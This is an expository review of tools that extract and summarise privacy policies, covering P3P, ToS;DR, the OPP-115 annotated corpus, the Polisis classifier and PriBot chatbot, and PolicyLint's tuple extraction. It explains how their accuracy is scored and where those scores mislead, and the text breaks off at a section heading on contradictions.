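# Extracting and Summarising Privacy Policies with NLP and Large Language Models: Accuracy and Human Review

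## What privacy policies say and how extraction from them is scored

A privacy policy is a legal document in which an organisation describes what personal data it collects, what it does with that data, who else receives it, and what rights people have over it. Nearly every website and app has one, but few people read them. Since the 2010s, researchers have built programs that extract individual statements from policies and store them in a structured form, and others that summarise policies for users. The early tools were classifiers that sorted paragraphs by topic. Later tools used grammatical analysis and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), and much recent work uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All of these tools make mistakes, so one proposal is to have software draft a notice or summary and a person correct it. How much this protects people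 depends on which mistakes the software makes, how often it makes them, and whether the reviewer notices them.

### What a policy contains and why companies publish one

The basic unit of a privacy policy is the data practice, which is something the company says it does with personal data, such as collecting a phone's location to show local advertising. Most policies cover the company's own collection and use of data, sharing with third parties, users' choices, retention, security, and how the company will announce changes. Adhikari, Das and Dewri (2025) note in *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies*, a survey of 109 papers, that no rule fixes the structure of a policy. Two companies can describe the same practice in quite different sentences.

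The legal idea behind privacy policies is "notice and choice", in which a company tells people what it does with their data, and people who object can opt out or go elsewhere. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) traces the idea to 1973, when the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set out principles that required notice of data collection and gave people control over further uses. Later versions also limited what an organisation could collect. US industry kept notice and choice but dropped the limits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed that reduced version in 2000.

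In 2008, McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* explained that American companies could choose whether to post a policy, but that the FTC treated a published policy as a promise and could bring a deception case against a company that broke it. Statutes have since made privacy policies compulsory. Adhikari and colleagues list the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the US rule on children's data (COPPA) among them. So the same text has to inform customers and protect the company in a dispute, and drafters who want room for future plans tend to use vague language.

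McDonald and Cranor's paper is better known for its estimate of how long policies take to read. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median of 2,514, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From web-traffic data they estimated that an American visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading every site's policy would therefore take about 244 hours a year, the point estimate in their results, within a range of 181 to 304. Their conclusion gives 201 hours instead, and later papers repeat that lower figure. *Polisis* (Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, 2018), which describes an early neural classifier for policies, is one of them. Skimming saves only some of the reading time. In an online test with 212 participants, just finding the company's street address, in the last few lines of the policy, took about six minutes.

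These figures describe the web in 2008. Policies have since grown longer and less readable, according to the long-term studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *The Privacy Quagmire* (Zhao, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) puts TikTok's policy at about 15,000 words and Meta's at more than 40,000. Reading Meta's policy at 250 words a minute would take over two and a half hours.

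### Extraction, summary and compliance

Researchers who want to lighten this burden have worked on three problems that are easy to confuse. One is extraction, which turns a policy's text into structured statements. For example, the invented sentence "We keep your purchase history for as long as your account is open" becomes roughly *company – retains – purchase history – until account closes*. Anyone can check the result against the sentence.

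A summary restates the policy in fewer words. The person or program writing it must also decide whether to include details such as purchase history, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every line in it is true. Judging compliance is a separate task, because the policy's wording alone does not establish whether a practice is lawful or whether the company really deletes a customer's records when they leave. Answering the legal question requires knowing the law that applies to that customer, and answering the factual one requires inspecting the company's systems. A tool can correctly extract the description of an unlawful practice, so a high extraction score is no evidence that the tool gives sound legal verdicts.

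Adhikari and colleagues counted 22 papers on classifying policy text, 15 on retrieving information from it and only one on summarising it. *SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 papers on privacy policies and related notices. Of these, 205 dealt with analysing the documents, 130 with consistency or compliance and 126 with usability. Many papers fit more than one category.

### Attempts before large-scale automation

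The most ambitious early plan was to have companies write their policies in a machine-readable format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, started formal work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 and published version 1.0 in 2002. A company that adopted P3P placed files at designated locations on its web server. The files were in XML, a general format for structured data, and used a fixed vocabulary for types of data, purposes and recipients. The user's browser fetched them, compared them with the user's preferences, and could warn of a mismatch or block a cookie. No extraction was needed because the company supplied the structured statements itself. Cranor writes that the original idea also had browsers negotiating terms with websites. The designers dropped negotiation because it was complicated, industry showed little interest,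 and some doubted that consumers would benefit.

Few companies adopted P3P. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) reports that about 10% of 5,739 websites tested in 2003 used it. Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported it.

Internet Explorer also gave sites a reason to send privacy codes whether or not they were true. By default, it rejected third-party cookies that arrived without a "compact policy", a string of three- and four-character codes summarising what the site did with its cookies. Leon and colleagues ran automatic checks on compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176. Thousands of sites used identical invalid strings that had circulated as a way to avoid the blocking, and 98% of the invalid strings left cookies unblocked at the browser's default setting. The checks covered only the codes, so a false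 policy written in valid codes would have passed. An earlier comparison of full P3P files with written policies had found conflicts at all 21 popular sites sampled.

Gaps in the code were especially harmful because P3P was designed to use positive declarations, in which a missing code meant that the site did not engage in the practice. A company that left out the codes for types of data had in effect declared that it collected none.

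W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006 for lack of industry participation. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), the next version of the standard, never advanced beyond a working group note, which W3C retired in August 2018. Microsoft removed P3P from Internet Explorer 11 with Windows 10, according to *No P3P headers*, a page in the manual for the website-checking tool webhint.

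The volunteer project "Terms of Service; Didn't Read" (ToS;DR), which began in June 2012, needed no cooperation from companies. According to its *About Us* page, contributors break a service's terms and privacy policy into small points, discuss each in public and score it from 1 to 10. The average score determines the service's class, from A for the best terms to E for those that raise very serious concerns. Readers can open a point to see the clause behind it, which few automatic tools of the time allowed.

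Coverage is the main weakness. Many services still had no class in February 2026, when Techtrp's *This Site Reads Privacy Policies So You Don't Have To* (2026) described the site. ToS;DR reports in an appeal for donations that its volunteers mostly pay the running costs themselves. A class is also a judgement of fairness, so it mixes what the company wrote with what the contributors think of it. Averaging can also hide a severe clause. For example, nine points scored at 8 and one at 1 average 7.3.

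### The OPP-115 dataset

In expert annotation, trained people read policies closely and label what they find. It is the slowest of the early approaches and has had the longest influence. Its main product is the OPP-115 corpus (Online Privacy Policies, set of 115), which Wilson, Schaub and colleagues built so that other researchers could train and test software on it (*The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus*, 2016).

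To get a varied sample, the researchers gathered 1,799 websites from the results of trending Google searches over one month in 2015. They sorted the sites into 15 sectors, such as news and shopping, and chose eight from each sector, including both more and less prominent ones. All were American sites with policies in English. Some shared a policy, which left 115 policies totalling about 267,000 words.

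A group of privacy, public-policy and legal experts developed the labelling scheme by testing it on real policies and revising it. Ten law students then labelled the policies, with three students working independently on each. They worked through each policy in segments of about a paragraph. For every data practice in a segment, the student chose one of ten categories, filled in its attributes, such as the type of information and the purpose, and marked the words that supported each choice. Students could enter "unspecified" for an attribute, because policies often leave such details open.

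| Category | What it covers | Practices labelled |
|---|---|---|
| First Party Collection/Use | How and why the company itself collects data | 8,956 |
| Third Party Sharing/Collection | What other parties receive or collect | 5,230 |
| Other | Introductions, contact details, anything that fits nowhere else | 3,551 |
| User Choice/Control | Options open to users | 1,791 |
| Data Security | How the company protects data | 1,009 |
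| International and Specific Audiences | Rules for groups such as children or Californians | 941 |
| User Access, Edit and Deletion | Whether users can see, correct or erase their data | 747 |
| Policy Change | How users learn of changes | 550 |
| Data Retention | How long the company keeps data | 370 |
| Do Not Track | Whether the site honours a browser's do-not-track signal | 90 |

The usually quoted total of 23,194 annotated practices overstates how many practices the policies contain. It combines the annotations of all three students, so a practice that all three spotted is counted three times.

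Students took an average of 72 minutes per policy. With three students labelling each of the 115 policies, that comes to roughly 414 hours, though sessions left open slightly inflate the figure. People could not label every policy on the web this way, or relabel a policy each time a company revised it. But the corpus remained useful as training data for Polisis and many later classifiers.

### How researchers score a tool

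Researchers can compare a tool's output with human labels, which they call the ground truth or gold standard. Suppose a policy has 10 statements labelled as being about collection, and a tool outputs 8 statements, of which 6 are right.

- **Precision** is the share of the tool's statements that are correct: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of the statements in the policy that the tool finds: 6 of 10, or 60%.
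- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 67%.

F1 is lower than the plain average of precision and recall when the two differ. For example, a tool that correctly extracts one of a policy's ten relevant statements and outputs nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The plain average is 55%, but the F1 is 18%.

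Wilson and colleagues used these measures for a first test of automatic labelling. They trained a support vector machine, a standard pre-neural classifier, on 75 of the policies and tested it on the other 40. It only had to name the categories present in each segment. F1 was 0.66 pooled over all categories, 0.75 for first-party collection and 0.12 for data retention. It was 1.0 for Do Not Track, where companies nearly always use the same phrase. The pooled figure therefore does not show how poorly the classifier identified data retention. It is also not comparable to an F1 for full statements, because labelling paragraphs by category is much easier than recovering who does what with which data.

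Another measure, Cohen's kappa, shows how much the people who label policies agree beyond what would be expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of a policy's 40 segments as describing collection, and 8 of the marked segments are the same. They also agree on the 28 segments that neither marked, so they agree on 36 of 40, or 90%. Much of that could be luck, because two people who each marked a quarter of the segments at random would agree 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 of the time, or 62.5%. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

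OPP-115 had three student annotators per policy, so Wilson and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's but handles more than two annotators. Kappa ranged from 0.49 for "Other" to 0.91 for Do Not Track, with 0.76 for both first-party collection and third-party sharing and 0.55 for retention. They warn against interpreting these values by the usual rules of thumb. The students labelled individual practices, but kappa measures only whether they agreed that a segment contained at least one practice of a given category.

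### Omission, hallucination and misrepresentation

Precision and recall count errors without describing them. Consider an invented clause with a condition and an exception:

> If you turn on location services, we share your precise location with our mapping provider, except when the app is in private mode.

A faithful extraction records the company as the sender, precise location as the data, the mapping provider as the recipient, location services as the condition and private mode as the exception.

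An *omission* is a statement in the policy that is missing from the output. Here, the output would not mention location sharing. A *hallucination* is a statement with no basis in the policy, such as "The company deletes location data after 30 days." A *misrepresentation* changes the meaning of a real clause. "The company shares your precise location with its mapping provider" drops the condition and the exception, which makes occasional sharing look constant. "The company does not share your precise location" presents the exception as the general rule. "The company shares your precise location with advertisers" names the wrong recipient.

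Omissions lower recall and hallucinations lower precision. A misrepresentation usually lowers both, since the output contains a false statement and lacks the true one. In the worked example, the two wrong statements could be one hallucination and one misrepresentation, and one of the four missing statements would then be the one the tool misrepresented. Precision and recall would be the same if both were hallucinations, though the harm to a reader might be very different.

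If the human labels used as ground truth record only the company, the data and the recipient, an extracted statement that omits its condition and exception counts as correct. A tool can therefore score well while misleading readers about the part that would let them avoid the sharing.

Software can also mistake conditions and exceptions for contradictions. Zhao and colleagues imagine a lawyer whose company never shares personal data except to comply with the law or with the user's consent. A human reader sees a general rule with two exceptions, but a programmer who translates this policy literally gets one rule that forbids all sharing and another that allows some, so the program reports a contradiction.

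Reviewers correcting the output can spot a wrong recipient or a lost condition if they have the clause in front of them. To find an omission, they have to go back and read the policy, because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing. Whether reviewers do this is an empirical question.

### When competent readers disagree

Many sentences in real policies are ambiguous, so the human labels treated so far as the truth often reflect only one possible reading. In "we may share information with partners," one reader takes "may" to mean that sharing happens from time to time, while another takes it to reserve a right the company has never used. "Partners" could mean the company's hosting provider or an advertising network. "Information" might mean names and addresses or only aggregate statistics. If a tool reports that the company shares personal data with advertisers, its score on that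 sentence depends on which reader wrote the labels.

Annotators also disagree about plainer sentences. In *Taking disagreements into consideration*, Wang, Ma and colleagues give examples from OPP-115, such as "You can delete cookies using your browser settings." Some annotators labelled it as first-party collection, presumably because it implies that the site sets cookies, while others did not. When Wilson and colleagues merged the students' annotations of the same practice, they took a majority vote on each attribute, but about a third of the mergers had no majority. The merged corpus marks these cases as "Unspecified", so disagreement among annotators can be mistaken for missing information in the policy.

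Wang and colleagues tested how the rule for combining annotators' labels affects scores. They trained four kinds of classifier on OPP-115 and built the ground truth from one annotator's labels, labels that two shared, labels that all three shared, majority labels, or anything that any annotator had marked. Changing the rule moved the scores by 0.03 to 0.06, while changing the classifier moved them by no more than 0.02, so a small difference between two tools can come from the labels alone. F1 was generally highest where all three annotators agreed, rising for "Other" from 0.82 to 0.91. This is weak evidence of a better tool, because requiring full agreement removes the sentences that people find hard. It also leaves few test sentences in the rare categories, with only six for Do Not Track.

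Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, object to OPP-115 on broader grounds. Its annotators saw one paragraph at a time, but a clause's meaning often depends on a definition elsewhere or on a separate document. Amazon's privacy policy, for example, sends the reader to a Cookies Notice for details, and a court can treat such a document as part of the policy. When a policy does not mention a subject, the law may supply a default, so "not mentioned" cannot simply mean "not done", which is what it meant in P3P.

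Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's dataset covers 149 firms and includes the linked documents. Two law students answered 64 questions about each firm and rated their confidence. For ten weeks, Marotta-Wurgler and Stein reviewed the disagreements with the students to find the causes. They reworded confusing questions, changed answer choices that did not fit the text or the law, and corrected obvious mistakes. Where a policy had more than one reasonable reading, they kept both answers. Agreement between the students rose roughly in line with their confidence, as one would expect if many of the remaining disagreements came from the text and not from carelessness. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein call the ground truth in such cases "effectively probabilistic". A fair test would therefore give a tool some credit for either reading and penalise it for presenting one as certain.

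Zhao and colleagues build the same caution into their extraction system's output. The system keeps phrases such as "legitimate business purposes" as undefined terms, so the output shows that any conclusion based on them still depends on a person deciding what they mean.

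## Labelling passages with neural classifiers: Polisis, 2018

OPP-115 gave researchers enough labelled text to train much more detailed classifiers than its creators' first one. The best known is Polisis, which Harkous and colleagues presented at a security conference in August 2018. Earlier tools answered a few fixed questions, such as whether a policy offered an opt-out from tracking. Polisis labels each segment of a policy with any of 10 broad categories and 122 detailed values, and other programs can search these labels. Harkous and colleagues built two such programs, one that assigns privacy icons and a chatbot called PriBot that answers questions.

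### From web page to segments

Polisis needs only the link to a policy. It opens the page in Chrome without a visible window, waits for everything to load, and strips out menus, headers, footers and scripts. Text inside collapsed sections is nearly always part of the page, so the program gets it without clicking anything. The scraped text covered 99% of what the researchers collected by hand from the policies of 200 popular websites.

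Polisis handles lists differently from other text because a list item may not make sense without the sentence that introduces it. For example, a policy might say "We share the following with advertising partners:" and then list "your location", which doesn't describe a practice on its own. When the items have 20 words or fewer, Polisis joins them to the introductory sentence as one paragraph. Longer items become separate paragraphs, each starting with a copy of the introductory sentence. Splitting up the longer items also prevents a long list that covers many practices from becoming a single segment with a mix of labels.

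The program then splits the text at the page's paragraph and section tags. It breaks up long pieces with GraphSeg, an algorithm that groups neighbouring sentences with related meanings. Every later step processes one segment at a time, so the classifiers cannot use a definition or exception from elsewhere in the policy.

### Word vectors and classifiers

A classifier trained only on examples that use "erase" may not recognise "delete". Word vectors reduce this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. To get vectors suited to privacy policies, Harkous and colleagues trained them on 130,326 policies downloaded through the policy links of Android apps. This training needs no human labels. The software they used, fastText, also learns vectors for fragments of three to six letters, which helps with spelling mistakes.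 PriBot found the right passage for the misspelled question "how much shoud i wait for you to delet my data".

The labelled examples came from OPP-115. Its scheme has 20 attributes with a total of 138 possible values, such as "location" for the type of information or "advertising" for the purpose. Polisis covers the 122 values with more than 20 labels each.

The classifiers work on two levels. At the top level, one classifier estimates the probability that a segment belongs to each category. Polisis keeps every category with a probability above 0.5, so a segment can have several. At the lower level, 20 classifiers each do the same for the values of one attribute. Polisis uses their output only when the segment has the matching category, since a retention period, for example, isn't relevant to a segment about policy changes.

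All of them are convolutional neural networks. Each one slides a three-word window along the segment and computes 200 scores at each position. It keeps only the highest value of each score, and two further layers turn those values into probabilities. A telling phrase therefore counts the same wherever it appears in the segment, but the network loses most of the information about which phrases were near each other.

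That matters for a sentence such as this invented one: "We use your email address to create your account, and we share your location with advertisers." Perfect classifiers would label it as follows:

| Level | Labels |
|---|---|
| Category | First Party Collection/Use; Third Party Sharing/Collection |
| Type of information | Contact; location |
| Purpose | Basic service feature; advertising |

The labels would be the same if the company shared the email address with advertisers but not the location. OPP-115 keeps each practice separate, but Polisis pools them into one set of labels per segment. The labels describe only how third parties get the data, such as from the company or by tracking people on its site, and don't name the recipients. Adhikari and colleagues note that most later classifiers also labelled whole segments, because corpora with labelled sentences were scarce.

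### From labels to an icon

A structured query is a set of conditions on the labels, such as "find segments about location data used for marketing, with an opt-out". Harkous and colleagues used such queries to reproduce five icons from Disconnect, a privacy software company. The icons drew on assessments by TRUSTe (now TrustArc), which certifies companies' privacy practices. Disconnect had described the icons only loosely, so the researchers wrote their own rules.

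The "Expected Use" icon is meant to warn people about unexpected uses of their data, which the researchers interpreted as advertising. Its colour depends on the segments labelled as both first-party collection and advertising. The icon is green if there are none, yellow if all of them also have an opt-in or opt-out label, and red otherwise.

Policy A and Policy B are invented examples. One segment of Policy A reads "We use your browsing history to choose the ads you see. Click here to opt out," and another reads "We also use your purchase history for advertising." One segment of Policy B reads "We use your browsing history to choose the ads you see," and a much later one reads "To stop receiving our newsletter, contact us."

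| Condition for a yellow icon | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| All advertising segments offer a choice | Red | Red |
| At least one advertising segment offers a choice | Yellow | Red |
| Any segment in the policy offers a choice | Yellow | Yellow |

The labels are correct and identical in every row, so better classifiers would not fix the two misleading icons. The strictest rule gives Policy A a red icon, which hides a real opt-out from readers. The loosest rule gives Policy B a yellow icon, which indicates an opt-out from advertising when the company offers only an opt-out from its newsletter.

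Harkous and colleagues tried all three rules on 354 real policies, most of which Disconnect had marked yellow. They measured the difference between the two sets of icons with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the colours occur in the same proportions and 1 when the sets share no colour. For the advertising icon, the distance was 0.71 with the strictest rule, 0.47 with the middle one and 0.22 with the loosest. For a similar icon covering tracking by other companies, the distances were 0.61, 0.50 and 0.19.

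The researchers read policies by hand and found that companies usually put opt-outs in a separate section. These opt-outs covered only a small part of the data, and several were unrelated to advertising or tracking. The researchers concluded that TRUSTe had probably been lenient, though Disconnect may also have assessed different versions of some policies. An earlier draft of the paper, shown in Harkous and colleagues' conference slides, called the loosest rule "highly unrealistic".

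The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only the overall proportions of each colour, so the icons for individual policies could still differ. The two stricter rules also rate a company too harshly if it describes a genuine advertising opt-out in a separate section. A human assessor who found the opt-out would be right to choose yellow.

The rules also have problems unrelated to opt-outs. Disconnect's description called for red when a policy did not disclose the practice, but the researchers' rule gives green when it finds no advertising segment. A policy therefore gets a green icon if it never mentions advertising or if the classifiers miss the passages that do. P3P had the same weakness, because it treated a missing code as a promise not to engage in the practice.

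Negation causes the opposite error. OPP-115 has a label that separates "does" from "does not", but the icon rules do not use it, so a segment that reads "We never use your data for advertising" could turn the icon red. The retention icon also does not reflect how long data is kept. Disconnect reserved green for data kept up to 12 months, but the OPP-115 labels do not record the length of the retention period. Under the researchers' rule, a company that states it keeps data for ten years gets a green icon.

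### How accurate the icons were

Harkous and colleagues trained the classifiers on 65 of the OPP-115 policies and tested them on the other 50. To test the icons, they applied the strictest version of the rules to both the law students' labels and Polisis's, and counted how often the resulting colours matched. The table also gives the score a program would get by always choosing the most common colour, calculated from the colour counts in the paper.

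| Icon | Matching icons | Always choosing the most common colour | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Use (advertising) | 92% | 82% | 0.76 |
| Expected Collection (tracking by others) | 88% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Precise Location | 84% | 64% | 0.68 |
| Data Retention | 80% | 58% | 0.63 |
| Children Privacy | 98% | 76% | 0.95 |
| Average | 88.4% | 70% | |

Polisis clearly does better than guessing, but the raw percentage for the advertising icon needs context. The students' labels made 41 of the 50 policies red, so a program that always answered "red" would match them 82% of the time. The children's icon is also easy to match, because it turns green if the policy has any segment about children, whatever the segment says.

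Since both sets of icons come from the same rules, 88.4% measures how well Polisis's labels can replace the students' labels when assigning icons. If a rule is wrong for a policy, both icons can have the same wrong colour and still count as a match. An icon's colour can also stay the same despite many classifier errors. For example, a policy with ten advertising segments and no opt-out stays red even if Polisis finds only two of those segments. *PolicyGPT* (2023), which describes a later tool built on a language model, nevertheless cites 88.4% as Polisis's accuracy "on the OPP-115 dataset", as if it were a score for labelling text.

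The researchers merged the three students' labels for each segment by counting a label as correct if any student had used it. This probably did not inflate Polisis's score, since other classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained on OPP-115 scored lower with this kind of merging than with a majority vote. But it makes a match with the merged labels harder to interpret, because they can contain a combination that no student chose, such as when one student marked only advertising in a segment and another marked only an opt-out.

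Harkous and colleagues compare their average with the agreement among three trained people who assessed privacy policies for Miyazaki and Krishnamurthy's *Internet seals of approval* (2002), a study of privacy certification. Those judges agreed 92.7% of the time on average, with a range of 88.3% to 98.3%. The two averages are close, but the judges assessed different policies more than 15 years earlier and did not use Polisis's icon rules. Harkous and colleagues conclude that Polisis matches the accuracy of expert analysis, which is more than this comparison supports. A fairer benchmark would apply the icon rules to each student's labels separately and count how often two students' icons match.

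### What the label scores hide

The paper also reports recall for the category classifier that PriBot uses to interpret questions. Recall averaged 0.83 and was lowest for data retention, at 0.67. The researchers tested this classifier on segments of policies, so the scores do not measure how well it handles users' questions.

The classifier found only about one-third of the retention segments, although its reported recall for that label was 0.67. Harkous and colleagues averaged each label's recall on segments that have it and on segments that do not, to avoid rewarding a classifier that gave every label to every segment. But a classifier that never used the retention label would still score 0.50, because it would find 0% of the retention segments and correctly leave the label off 100% of the others.

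Retention segments are rare, so the classifier is almost always right about segments that lack the label. If its recall on those segments is close to 1, its recall on actual retention segments must be about 0.34, because (0.34 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.67.

The same arithmetic gives worse results for some of the detailed values in the paper's appendix. Eight segments in the test policies were about health information, and the reported recall of 0.56 corresponds to finding one of them. Another eight segments stated that the company keeps data indefinitely. For these, the recall of 0.48 and precision of 0.45 fit a classifier that found none of them and wrongly applied the label to a few other segments. Readers of a policy would probably want to know about both practices.

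Too few examples are one likely cause. *A Comparative Study of Sequence Classification Models for Privacy Policy Coverage Analysis* (2020) examined which words led a similar network to choose each category. The words were clear signals for common categories but ambiguous for data retention.

All of these tests used policies written by people with no reason to fool a classifier. Harkous and colleagues warn that a company could choose unusual synonyms that keep a policy's meaning but cause Polisis to mislabel it.

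### PriBot

PriBot answers a question by quoting segments of the policy. It runs the question and every segment through the classifiers, then ranks the segments by how well their labels match the question's. For each value and its parent category, it multiplies the value's probability by the square of the category's probability, which gives the category more weight. If *β* stands for these numbers in the question and *α* for those in a segment, the score is:

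score = [sum of *β* × min(*β*, *α*)] ÷ [sum of *β*²] × certainty

Certainty is 1 when the classifier puts the segment firmly in one category and 0 when it finds all categories equally likely. Suppose a question has a probability of 0.9 for third-party sharing and 0.8 for location, so *β* = 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648. A segment with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for the same labels has *α* = 0.8² × 0.7 = 0.448. If these were the only labels involved, the ratio would be 0.448 ÷ 0.648, or 0.69, and multiplying it by a certainty of 0.9 would give a score of 0.62. Extra topics in a segment do not reduce the ratio, because segments are usually longer than questions and cover more.

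PriBot only quotes the policy, so it cannot hallucinate a clause, but it can still choose the wrong segment or leave out an exception. To help with exceptions, Harkous and colleagues added a warning that appears when one of the top answers describes sharing and another denies it.

The researchers tested PriBot on 120 questions that customers had asked companies on Twitter. Before seeing any of its answers, two of them marked the segments that best answered each question. The policies had 45 segments on average. PriBot's first answer was correct for 68% of the questions, compared with 39% for a keyword search and 8% for segments chosen at random. At least one of its top three answers was correct for 82% of the questions.

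PriBot also calculates a confidence score for each answer, but the score predicted errors only weakly. Accepting only answers that scored above 0.6 raised the accuracy of the first answer from 68% to 70%.

In a second test, 700 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated answers from one of four methods. Those who saw PriBot's answers found at least one of its top three relevant for 89% of the questions. Workers who saw random segments found at least one of three relevant for 76%, so PriBot's result is less impressive than it sounds.

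The difference was larger for the first answer alone, at 70% for PriBot and 37% for random segments. But the researchers had judged random first answers correct only 8% of the time, so the crowdworkers were much more lenient. They rated each answer next to the question, without the rest of the policy to check it against. Harkous and colleagues suspect that some people accepted answers on the right topic even when the details were irrelevant. The researchers' 82% is therefore better evidence of accuracy than the crowdworkers' 89%. The crowdworkers' leniency also suggests that ordinary users would miss many of the chatbot's mistakes.

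### Tools built on Polisis

Other researchers soon used Polisis to study policies in bulk. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) compared versions of 6,278 policies from before and after the GDPR took effect. Across several measures of what a policy covers, an average of 15.1% of the EU policies improved and 10.3% got worse. Classifier errors could affect a gap this small. Polisis was trained on labelled American policies collected before the GDPR applied, so it may label the new wording more or less accurately than the old.

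*OVRseen* (2021) shows in more detail how errors carry over. The researchers studied the data that 140 virtual-reality apps sent out, and used Polisis to find out why the apps collected it. The apps' policies disclosed 359 data flows (a data flow is a type of data going from an app to a recipient). For 66 of them, Polisis reported that the text was too short to analyse. The remaining flows corresponded to 141 segments, which three of the researchers then labelled by hand.

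Polisis had 80% precision and 79% recall overall on these segments. These figures don't count correctly omitted labels as successes, so they are stricter than the original paper's. Recall was only 45% (9 of 20 segments) for basic service features, such as an app needing data to work at all.

*OVRseen* reported that only 31% of the flows, counted once for each purpose, served an app's core functions. Polisis missed service features, which lowers that share. It also applied the "legal requirement" label too often, which raises the share because the researchers counted legal purposes as core functions. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. Because Polisis attaches purposes to whole segments, a data flow can also get a purpose that belongs to a neighbouring sentence.

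The best-known tool for ordinary users is PrivacyInjector, a browser extension that Windl, Henze and colleagues presented in *Automating Contextual Privacy Policies* (2022). It shows parts of a policy where they are relevant. On a page with a cookie banner, for example, it places an icon next to the banner, and clicking the icon opens a sidebar with the policy's passages about cookies. Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier versions of this idea were hard to scale because people had to choose the text for every context by hand.

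PrivacyInjector uses classifiers that its developers trained following Polisis's design, not the original Polisis, according to *Enhance Privacy Policy Communication with Automated Information Extraction*, a guide for designers of privacy notices. The extension therefore has the same kinds of weaknesses, though not necessarily the same errors on a given policy. If its classifiers miss a passage about location, that passage will not appear beside a location request.

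The extension also has to recognise what is on the page, which is a separate source of error. *A New Hope* (2024), which proposes a similar tool for mobile apps, criticises PrivacyInjector for relying on ad hoc analysis of each page's HTML. Users in trials rated the extension highly and reported thinking more about their privacy, but these ratings do not measure how many relevant passages it missed.

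Researchers can no longer easily check the studies that used the original service. Its code was never public, and the *OVRseen* researchers wrote that they knew very little about how it split and processed text. The designers' guide reports that the website and browser extensions have stopped working, but Harkous and colleagues' Chrome Web Store listing, dated August 2022, still offers an "AI-powered summary of any privacy policy".

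The Polisis design remained in use after the service ended. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) kept the two levels but replaced the convolutional networks with BERT, an early language model that takes surrounding words into account. Its attribute classifiers scored about 10% higher on average, and its category classifier roughly matched the level of agreement among the OPP-115 annotators.

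*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) used a similar version to compare Apple's privacy labels with apps' policies. Because OPP-115 was old by then, the researchers also checked the output by hand on 50 segments for each of 35 attributes. Both projects improved the labels, but each segment still had a single set of labels that did not link a type of data to its recipient.

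## Extracting who collects what, one sentence at a time, 2019 to 2022

Researchers began to extract collection tuples to record which data goes to which recipient. Each tuple has the form (entity, collect, data type), where the entity is whoever receives the data, as in (advertisers, collect, location). A tuple can also be negative, as in (advertisers, not collect, location).

*PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) used tuples to find policies that contradict themselves. One recipe app's policy, for example, contained the sentence "We do not collect personally identifiable information from our users" and later one about collecting email addresses. To detect the conflict, a program has to interpret the "not" correctly and have a record that email addresses are personal information.

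### How PolicyLint builds a tuple

PolicyLint uses the policies themselves to build two ontologies, one for types of data and one for recipients, that record which terms include others. Companies often explain a broad term by giving examples, as in "demographic information, such as your age and gender", and the program searches thousands of policies for nine wordings of this kind. If policies differ on which of two terms is broader, it uses the more common version. It can therefore apply other companies' definitions to a policy that defines the terms differently.

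Andow and colleagues retrained an existing language model to find data types and entities in sentences, using 500 sentences they had labelled by hand. On 100 other sentences, the model found 82% of the data types and entities, and 84% of its labels were correct.

The program then parses the sentence into a tree that links each verb to its subject, objects and modifiers. It keeps the branches that connect data types and entities to any of 23 verbs of sharing or collecting, such as "disclose", "sell" and "gather". If what remains matches one of 82 patterns, the program extracts a statement. Andow and colleagues produced these patterns from just 16 sentence templates, so PolicyLint misses practices that companies describe in less common ways.

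### A sentence with a negation and an exception

Consider this invented sentence:

> If you play as a guest, we do not share your personal information with advertisers, except for your device identifier.

PolicyLint labels "we" and "advertisers" as entities and the two kinds of data as data types. It marks "share" as negated. It drops "If you play as a guest", because "play" is not one of its verbs. The exception contains only a data type, so the program creates a second statement about that data with the negation removed. Finally, it converts both statements into collection tuples:

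| Statement | Collection tuples |
|---|---|
| We do not share personal information with advertisers | (advertisers, not collect, personal information); (we, collect, personal information) |
| We share the device identifier with advertisers | (advertisers, collect, device identifier); (we, collect, device identifier) |

The tuple (we, collect, personal information) is a guess based on Andow and colleagues' assumption that a company that promises not to share data has that data. But a company with no health records might still write "We do not share your health records" to reassure customers, and a tuple inferred from that sentence would be false.

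PolicyLint ignores conflicts between tuples from the same sentence, so it does not report this exception as a contradiction. Losing the condition is a bigger problem. If the policy continues, "When you create an account, we share your email address with advertisers," PolicyLint extracts (advertisers, collect, email address) and reports a contradiction, although one sentence is about guests and the other about account holders.

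PolicyLint also omits consent requirements, reducing "We will not collect your personal information without your consent" to (we, collect, personal information). It ignores exceptions to affirmative statements, such as the one in "We share your personal information, except your email address." Because it analyses each sentence separately, it cannot work out what "this information" means when the data types are in the sentence before. Andow and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot extract conditions or purposes.

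### Contradictions in 11,430 policies

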